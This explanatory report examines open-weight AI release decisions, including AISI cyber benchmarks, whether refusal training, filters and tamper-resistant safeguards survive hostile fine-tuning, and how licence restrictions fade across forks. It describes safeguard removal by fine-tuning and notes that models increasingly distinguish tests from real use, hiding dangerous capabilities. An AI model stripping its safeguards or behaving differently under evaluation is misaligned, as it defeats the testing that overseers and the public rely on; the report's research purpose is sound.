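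In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report by the research group on what GLM-5.3 could do in practice. The model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before those fixes reached users. This is evidence of real danger, but it doesn't establish how much GLM-5.3 added, which depends on whether earlier open models could do the same.

Thinking Machines explains the purpose of staging in more detail. Defenders get early access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, while selected safety researchers examine its internal workings. Finally, the public uses the model under supervision, which reveals patterns of misuse before the controls are removed. The company stresses that these stages don't have to end in publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that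 developers widen access based on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent.

One of Thinking Machines' stages is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt a model that stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor them and revoke their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so its policy also suits its business, but hosted fine-tuning does provide many of the benefits of open weights while leaving the company in control. A larger problem is that Thinking Machines has yet to say what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop. It acknowledges that its essay is not a complete release standard and promises a more detailed one.

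### One release decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published measurements that can be used to work through a release decision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open models with closed ones, both on narrow tasks that each require a particular cybersecurity skill and on long simulated attacks on computer networks.

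On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI therefore estimates that the best open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI is less certain of the simulated-attack result because it used fewer of those tests. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

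Suppose that in July 2026 a company has a model whose worst-case version matches Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks. Anyone can already download GLM-5.2, which is about as capable. AISI also found that the safeguards on the open models it tested hardly impeded its tests. Publishing the new model would therefore add little to what attackers could do.

The company should also compare costs, because a cheaper model lets attackers try more often. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. A new model that matched GLM-5.2's scores at a small fraction of its price could still add considerable risk.

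Now suppose the company's model instead matches Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, another developer would publish an equivalent between August and November. A release in July would make the capability freely available

(April + 4 months) − July = 1 month

to

(April + 7 months) − July = 4 months

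earlier than otherwise. Defenders would lose this time to prepare. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the April advances, so the real loss could be much longer. The company would do better to give defenders access, keep the weights private and reconsider when another open model catches up.

A company would have to repeat the comparison often. Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3 within weeks of AISI's report. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and helped with them without refusing.

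The choice of comparison can also determine the answer. In AISI's tests, the most capable models have consistently been closed, so a company that compared its open model only with the best closed ones would always find that it added nothing. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. This favors the open model, because a real attacker would also have to avoid detection. Kapoor and colleagues note, on the other side, that safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. The fair comparison is with what attackers can actually get from a closed model, which is difficult to measure.

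### Problems with judging by marginal risk

Small increases in risk add up. Imagine that a score of 80 on some test would make a model seriously dangerous, that the best open model scores 50, and that developers consider it acceptable to exceed the best available model by three points. After ten releases, the best open model would score

50 + (10 × 3) = 80,

although no company had added more than three points. If one in four of the families that Paskov and colleagues counted had taken such a step, this would have taken about 17 months. Advances can also be much larger, as with GLM-5.3's 30-point lead over its predecessor on ExploitBench.

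Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold. A developer could also compare each new model with the open models available on a fixed date, which would show the full 30 points.

None of these replies gives a company much reason to hold back alone when its competitors are about to publish equally capable models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can identify where companies need to coordinate but can't make them do it. An absolute limit would work much better if every major developer observed it, whether by agreement or by law.

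These tests also leave out the benefits of releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their marginal risk framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it cannot weigh added risk against added benefits, or count what the public loses when a company withholds a model. A model that slightly helps attackers might help defenders more, which is a good reason not to treat every increase in risk as decisive. This argument is less persuasive for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

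Analysts also seldom measure the baseline properly. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps needed to establish marginal risk. They note that these studies are insufficient to prove an increase in risk, though not necessarily wrong. For the same reason, a company can't cite them to prove there was no increase. Government institutes could help by running the same tests on the leading open models and publishing the results, as AISI has begun to do for cybersecurity. To support worst-case comparisons, they would also need to fine-tune those models as an attacker would.

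The most serious problem is that developers judge their own models. A company chooses the threshold, the imagined attacker, the comparison models and usually the outside testers. It also has an interest in the result, and a weak attempt to make a model dangerous can produce much the same result as a strong attempt on a safe model. Wallace and colleagues reduced this concern by describing the attacker's budget and listing several methods that failed. Thinking Machines published less detail. In *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) remarked that the model's documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

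Even an honest and determined developer's tests can only show the minimum that an attacker could achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. Because the weights remain available, attackers can also later use data and methods that didn't exist at the time of the test. A developer can allow for these limits by setting its threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, which is another reason for the lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend.

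Outside testers with full access to the weights would provide a better check, especially if they could publish their findings whatever the result. When they test the model matters as much as their independence. AISI published its results on GLM-5.2 after the weights were public, and said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once its weights were public too. Defenders and the next developer could use AISI's findings, but it would be too late for them to change either release. An institute like AISI could usefully have examined GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when Z.ai's chosen partners were examining it, provided that Z.ai was prepared to wait for the results.

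## Do a model's safeguards survive in its forks?

A company that finds a dangerous ability when testing a model can keep the weights private or try to build in a safeguard that keeps working after other people modify the model. How long a safeguard lasts depends mostly on where the developer put it.

### Where developers put safeguards

Developers can build a safeguard into the training data by leaving out hazardous text, so the model never learns what that text contains. Other safeguards are in the trained weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and some also try "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has. Developers can also put separate software around the model to check requests and answers.

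| Where the safeguard is | Example | Does it come with a download? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out text about dangerous viruses | Yes, because the model never learned it |
| Trained weights | Training to refuse, unlearning | Yes, until somebody changes the weights |
| Separate filter | A second model that screens requests and answers | Only if the user installs it and leaves it on |
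| Developer's servers | Watching for misuse, banning customers | No |

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish the filters Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard, respectively, to go with their models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Stephen Casper and others, calls such tools valuable but notes that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

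A company that packages a model and its filter in one distribution can have the filter running from the start, while somebody who downloads only the weights has to know that the filter exists to use it. A filter also has an advantage over refusals because it is a separate model, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it.

### Losing safeguards by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. A developer who fine-tunes a fork only to sort invoices better may therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities without removing them, so more training can disturb the wrapper and expose those abilities again.

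Later work found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a more ambitious safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of the new data. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers trained them to write insecure code. A developer who fine-tuned a model on a lot of unreviewed code might conceivably cause something similar by mistake, though the experiment doesn't show how bad the code would have to be.

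Making a fork by merging or quantising a model can also impair its safety, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Some forks have few safeguards to lose. InstructLab's community version of Granite, for example, never had dedicated safety training.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard. The training program then repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how much harmful ability the attacker would gain, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt gains less. In simplified form, it minimises

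a × (harmful ability after the simulated attack) + b × (ordinary ability lost),

where a and b set the importance of each goal. The second term is there because a developer could make any model harmless by overwriting its weights with noise.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which checked how well the method held up, says they had earlier claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

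Qi and colleagues also tested a defence called RepNoise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 examples. Small changes to the original tests made both defences much less effective. Sometimes repeating nearly the same test, with random variation between runs, was enough. Qi and colleagues also found that models often retain supposedly unlearned information in a form that is easy to recover.

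One recommendation is that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. Makers of safes already do this. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools, not that it is burglar-proof.

Newer defences have not done much better. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen, twelve of them published since 2025. Some are meant to stop harmful training from taking effect, and others to make such training ruin the model's general abilities, so that the result is useless to the attacker. All fifteen assume limits on the attacker, such as a short training run, but nothing enforces those limits once the weights are public.

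Zloczower and colleagues tested six of these defences on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, continuing one standard attack and checking the models along the way. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive runs on Llama 3.1, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. The researchers didn't tailor the attack to any defence, so a determined attacker could presumably do better.

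However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some models became more harmful only while losing general ability. These methods can evidently delay an attacker and may deter a casual one.

### Leaving dangerous text out

Filtering the training data is more promising because it leaves much less in the weights for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version ran the flagged documents in the final phase through a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 per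 cent of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing randomly among the four options would score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model did not see the options together.

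The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Harmless fine-tuning, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models.

This is the best result of any safeguard discussed here, but the attack was still small. Counted in tokens, it amounted to about

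(305 × 10⁶) / (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.06 per cent

of the original training. It took 17 hours on two chips, whereas the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had at least a million dollars for computing.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They suspect that good data would be harder to get. The datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. It seems plausible that getting data would hold back an amateur, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a government weapons programme.

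### What filtering leaves exposed

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood hostile fine-tuning together with supplied information.

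How much this matters is disputed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. But human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be less useful to an attacker even with access to the web. *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

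Filtering training data also works better for keeping out dangerous knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Removing toxic text has not reliably made models resist becoming toxic, and has sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts, found in few documents, to help with a weapon, but needs no particular knowledge to be abusive.

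Success may also depend on how a developer does the filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, although developers disclose too little about their methods for a proper comparison. Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful to a defender. The developer of a model like GLM-5.3 can't remove everything about software flaws from the training data and expect the model to remain good at fixing them.

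### Keeping abilities in separate modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers. A company could train one model with virology and one without, but it would have to pay for both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method called GRAM, in which the model has a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. The virology module learns from every training text about viruses, while the core learns from only some of them, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module.

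A sponsor could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers. Turning the module off would not be enough for an open release, because anyone who downloaded the weights could turn it back on.

Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing modules had nearly the same effect as filtering at every size. It took one training run to produce all five versions of the model, while filtering required five runs.

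The researchers measured what a model knew by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.60 on a subject means that the model does as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. When only half the data was labelled by subject, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, because the filter let unlabelled text through. GRAM's better removal with incomplete labels is an advantage for companies with trillions of tokens to sort.

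Even 0.60 is far from ignorance. Roland and colleagues think that much of small models' apparent knowledge of any subject comes from a general grasp of language. Scores on removed subjects fell as model size increased, which supports this view and suggests that the method might work better in larger models.

Their test of hostile fine-tuning was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of the missing ability even from filtered models. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their largest model was much smaller than Muse Spark Open.

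An adapter can do a similar job. The developer trains a base model without the sensitive text, trains an adapter on that text, and publishes only the base. In these experiments, this method worked about as well as GRAM when the data were fully labelled, but performance fell when several adapters ran at once. A sponsor that already uses adapters might find this easier than redesigning its model.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

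*Open Technical Problems* sets out what researchers would have to solve before sponsors could rely on technical safeguards for open weights.

| Area | Number of problems | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | How to make unlearning last; how to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information it looks up |
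| Tests of modified models | 4 | What a standard test should include; which modifications to try; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | 3 | How to protect the private part of a model that runs partly on users' machines; how to make this fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | 3 | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to work out ancestry on a large scale; how to prove what training a model has had |

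Several of these problems affect each other. For example, a developer that doesn't know which modifications to test can't tell whether a new kind of unlearning works, and may choose a defence that only looks strong.

Sponsors publish little about any of this. The review examined reports on ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and the one on IBM's Granite 3.3 gave it a full section, but some of those passages concerned later training rather than the initial data. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported a worst-case evaluation. Companies may do more than they publish, and they could reasonably leave out tamper-resistant methods that don't yet work, but a business choosing a model to fork can't learn much from these omissions.

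### Careless forks and hostile forks

Qi and colleagues distinguish between an average user who removes a safeguard by accident and an adversary who removes it on purpose. A sponsor needs to consider the two cases separately, because a safeguard that fails against the adversary may still help the average user.

Most people who fine-tune a model to sort invoices would be glad to keep its safeguards. They may leave a filter on if it came with the software, and rerun a short refusal test if the sponsor supplies one. They won't spend weeks trying to defeat a tamper-resistant model. Each fork that keeps its safeguards is a gain, so a method that preserves them in 90 per cent of forks made by careless developers would be worth having.

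The same success rate would be poor against hostile forks. Suppose ten teams try to strip a model's safeguards, and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If one team removes a model's safeguards and publishes its fork, other people may not need to remove them themselves. Such forks are already common. According to *Open Technical Problems*, developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

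A sponsor can justify refusal training and companion filters as protection for ordinary users, but it shouldn't cite them as reasons why a dangerous model is safe to publish. Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data is a better reason, at least for biology, provided that the sponsor also tests a maliciously modified version before release. But the sponsor has to choose what to filter before the most expensive part of training, when it doesn't yet know how capable the model will be. If it later discovers that hazardous documents remained in the data, it may have to train the model again.

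## Do licence terms bind the people who modify a model?

A company that can't build a lasting safeguard into its weights can still forbid misuse in the licence, which lets others copy and change the model on certain conditions. A licence has no technical effect on the model, so it works only if people choose to follow it or fear legal action. An established company that downloads the model from its sponsor will probably comply, but somebody who downloads a fork of a fork may never have seen the original terms.

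### What the main licences require

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties of someone who publishes a fork | Extra terms for large companies | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | None | No specific clause |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | None | As for MIT | Display the model's name prominently | No specific clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changes | None | Suing over patents in the model ends the patent licence |
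| OpenMDW 1.1 | None | Keep the licence and notices | None | Suing over patents or copyright in the model |
| Llama community licence | Those in Meta's use policy | Include the licence, credit Llama and use its name | Ask Meta for a separate licence | Breaking the terms |
| Responsible AI Licences | Those listed in the licence | Impose the same restrictions on later users | Usually none | The developer may restrict use after a breach |

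The MIT licence's only condition is that people who share the model include the original notice and terms. Moonshot kept this condition in its version for Kimi K2 (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Modified MIT License*) and added another. The added condition doesn't affect small developers, because it applies only to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue (quoted in Willison, 2026).

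Restrictions on use carry over to forks only if the licence has a further clause to that effect. An older DeepSeek licence, also in ScanCode LicenseDB, required anyone who hosted or distributed a fork to include the restrictions in their own agreement with users. Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, generally require this too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore counts it as a conflict when a fork of a RAIL-licensed model has some other kind of licence.

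Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 makes a separate acceptable use policy part of the agreement. tianpan.co's *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026) gives the licence's limit on large companies as 700 million monthly users at the time of release. The Llama 3 licence forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, but since Llama 3.1 Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

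OpenMDW is a permissive licence written for models instead of software. The Linux Foundation developed it with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, and released version 1.1 in May 2026. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so a company can put weights, code, data and documents under one licence. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) adds that the licence puts no conditions on how people use a model's outputs.

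Nvidia has adopted OpenMDW in place of its own terms, but Red Hat seems unlikely to follow. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that he sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. He expects some people to object to its lawsuit clause. Under that clause, a programmer who sued over a model trained on their code without permission could lose the right to use that model.

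Terms can differ within a single family of models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists an Apache licence for three of the four sizes of Qwen2.5 used in its experiments and a non-commercial licence for the smallest. Google published the code for Gemma 2 under Apache 2.0 and the weights under its own, more restrictive terms. It switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, but this doesn't change the terms of forks of earlier versions.

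DeepSeek has also moved from its own licence to MIT, but there is no general trend towards permissive terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with use policies were gaining share of downloads. Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026, and TechTarget reports that half of the 40 he classed as not closed were only "weights available". This category is looser than open weights and may involve restrictions on use.

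### How many models have a use policy?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They checked each model card, the page that describes a model to potential users, for a licence, an acceptable use policy and safety information.

In one study, 85.0 per cent of the models stated a licence, 61.4 per cent used a permissive one, and only 21.2 per cent referred to a use policy. A cautious company couldn't be sure it had permission to use the 15 per cent without an explicit licence, let alone fork them.

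The count of use policies leaves out Qwen, which accounts for 96 of the 500 models. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share to

(106 + 96) / 500 ≈ 40 per cent.

Chae and colleagues were right to exclude Alibaba's policy, because someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face has no obvious way of learning that it exists. Alibaba's listed responses to violations include warnings and removal, which make more sense for customers of an online service than for people running a downloaded model.

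Safety information is more common, at 75.2 per cent of models, but this figure is probably too high because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, some of them very general. For example, their category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would count. They also found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the number of these keywords in its card; a card's content depends mainly on who published the model.

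### Copyright, contracts and consent

A licence can bind people through a contract, which covers only those who agreed to it, or through copyright, which applies to everyone, including people who have never read the licence. Anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, which can come with conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that ignoring an open source licence's conditions, such as crediting the original author, could be copyright infringement.

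It is doubtful whether copyright protects weights. American law requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights' values. Chae and colleagues consider weights less likely than code to qualify, though they note there is no settled precedent. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data". A sponsor could reply that its staff chose the training data and designed the model, and a court might accept that as enough human authorship.

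If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, Moonshot can't use copyright to make forks carry the notice its permissive licence requires, just as Meta can't use it to enforce a list of forbidden uses. A permissive licence would still be useful as a promise not to sue, especially over patents.

Courts would also have to decide which models count as derivatives of the original. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, but a distilled model copies none of them. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that the Creative Commons licences were written for creative works and that no court has defined a derivative of a model.

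Without copyright, a sponsor has to show that the other person accepted a contract. Meta can do this fairly easily for people who download Llama from its official pages, because it asks them to accept its terms first. Acceptance is harder to show when a policy is only linked. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another US appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to terms the bookseller had linked at the bottom of its web pages. Chae and colleagues cite the case as an example of how American courts are sceptical of linked terms that people had no real notice of. Courts elsewhere may rule differently.

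Chae and colleagues argue that a permissive licence would often override a use policy published with it. The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, so an approved licence can't ban military or medical use, for example. Apache 2.0, an approved licence, gives everyone a broad and irrevocable right to use the work and lists all the conditions for passing it on, without requiring them to accept any other terms. If Alibaba published a model under Apache 2.0 and then tried to enforce its usage policy against someone who had downloaded it, that person could cite the licence in their defence.

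Some users choose permissively licensed models for this reason. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run gpt-oss on a classified network without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI.

### From an original model to a product

Suppose a developer accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama 3.1 and fine-tunes it to summarise contracts. She publishes the fork under a name that begins with "Llama", includes Meta's licence and links to the use policy, so all the terms are still in place.

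A second developer finds her fork and quantises it to run on a laptop. He uses a program that writes a short model card automatically. He gives the file a new name and selects Apache 2.0 as the licence on the website because he thinks of Llama as open source. The page now omits the forbidden uses, the Llama name and the limit on very large companies, although the model works almost exactly as before.

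A software company then searches for models labelled Apache 2.0, finds the quantised fork and builds it into an app. Its lawyers check the label and approve the fork.

The second developer had no right to replace Meta's licence. If copyright protects the weights, the company is infringing it even though it acted in good faith, and Meta could demand that it stop. If copyright doesn't protect them, Meta needs a contract to enforce its terms, and the company never made one with Meta. The second developer may not have made one either, since he got the weights from the first fork. Only the first developer clearly agreed to Meta's terms, and she followed them.

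*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* describes a set of Central Kurdish text-to-speech models built from F5-TTS, a speech model whose code has an MIT licence but whose weights are for non-commercial use only. The card for the new models doesn't explain these inherited terms. The developers put the whole release under a Creative Commons licence that forbids sharing adapted versions, but the card invites a use that those terms may not allow. The paper recommends separate licences for recordings, transcripts, weights and code, and doesn't blame the developers for the restrictions they inherited.

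### How restrictions fade across forks

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how often restrictions disappear. It uses the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face, collected in October 2025, and identifies 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. The study starts with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traces their descendants for up to ten generations, reaching 133,812 models.

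A program searched each licence for prohibitions near words such as "surveillance" or "malware". The researchers checked its results against 200 licences that they had classified by other means. In that sample, 96 per cent of the licences it flagged contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91 per cent of the licences that contained them.

The share of forks with a visible restriction fell by half every 1.31 generations. On a curve that starts at 100 per cent, the share after n generations is

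2^(−n / 1.31),

which gives about 59 per cent after one generation, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. The app in the example above used a second-generation fork, so by this estimate it was already more likely than not that Meta's restrictions would have vanished from the page.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often it was possible to tell from the public record whether a restriction applied. A fork failed this test if its licence or an ancestor's was missing or unrecognised, or if it merged models with conflicting licences without explaining how to reconcile them. In the first generation, 38 per cent of forks passed. The figure was sometimes above half in the next three generations, then fell to 26 per cent in the sixth and 9 per cent in the seventh.

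The paper defines a "governance horizon" as the first generation in which no more than 20 per cent of models pass, and places it at the seventh. This makes the system sound better than it is, because with a cut-off of 40 per cent the horizon would be the first generation. On the other hand, the researchers classed a licence as unknown if it was neither restrictive in their sense nor on their list of permissive ones, so some of the forks that failed may have had a clear licence of another kind. Xu and colleagues also stress that a missing notice doesn't cancel a legal duty. It does leave people unable to find out what the duty is.

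Merged models lost their licence restrictions slightly more often when restricted parents were combined with unrestricted ones. Of these merges, 6.6 per cent had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parents with known terms were restricted. The age of the models might explain part of the difference.

Xu and colleagues compared models with Python software packages, starting with those under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, average licence restrictiveness dropped from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They attribute the difference between packages and models to the way packages declare their dependencies in a machine-readable form. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish that better labels would fix the problem for models, because a package that uses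 another package is not a modified copy of it, so the two measurements aren't the same.

Model cards are an unreliable way to pass on licence terms. Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter over successive generations of models and increasingly contain phrases such as "automatically generated". They also counted 162 kinds of licence on Hugging Face, which makes mistakes likely even among people trying to follow the rules.

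Most of the remaining restrictions disappear when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) reports that only 0.4 per cent of licences written for machine learning were kept at this step, against 25.3 per cent of licences like the GPL. Some of these changes may be lawful, since an application's code can have a different licence from the model it uses. But 0.4 per cent is so low that many application developers must be overlooking the terms.

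Xu and colleagues simulated several fixes that a hosting platform could impose. Having forks inherit their parents' restrictions made almost no difference until the platform fixed well over half of the unclear cases, partly because some families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare its terms, and treating those with nothing to inherit as restricted, worked better. At 75 per cent enforcement, the average horizon moved from the seventh generation to about the twentieth, although individual simulations varied widely. However, this rule would also restrict some models whose developers never wanted restrictions.

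### Two disputes over credit

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found an identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5". According to VentureBeat, he said Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and had probably forgotten to do so for the new one.

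Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 required companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor earned more than that, and its product showed only "Composer 2". Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised concerns about a breach, then said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies. A Cursor co-founder acknowledged that leaving out Kimi had been a mistake.

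The private arrangement may have replaced the public licence's naming rule, so it isn't clear that Cursor ever broke the licence. Outsiders couldn't have learned of the arrangement from the model or the licence. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. But the naming rule applies to derivative works however much someone has changed the original model.

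The second dispute involved the Japanese company Rakuten and a much simpler licence. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek published an improved version of its V3 model under the MIT licence in March 2025. According to the technology site KOCPC, Rakuten based its AI 3.0 model on V3 but removed DeepSeek's licence file and released the result under Apache 2.0. After public criticism, the company added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. If KOCPC's account is right, Rakuten initially failed to meet the MIT licence's only condition.

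Publicity quickly settled the disputes involving Cursor and Rakuten, and neither produced a court ruling on whether the licence was enforceable. Both companies had reputations to protect and customers who might care. An anonymous developer who removes a model's safeguards has much less to lose from criticism and may want the attention.

### Should licences restrict how people use models?

Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. Their version refers to models and outputs instead of source code, covers rights besides copyright, and replaces the usual notice file with a model card. It also adds a use policy borrowed from Llama 4 and lets the original developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaks it. That person would have to stop using and distributing the model and all forks of it.

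This would remove the contradiction between a permissive licence and a separate policy. It would also give people better notice, since the list of forbidden uses would come with the licence. But a later developer could still leave the licence out, and the original developer would still need copyright or a contract to enforce it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that violations are hard to detect. They suggest supplementing lawsuits with required acknowledgements at download, reports from users and removal of offending models by hosting platforms.

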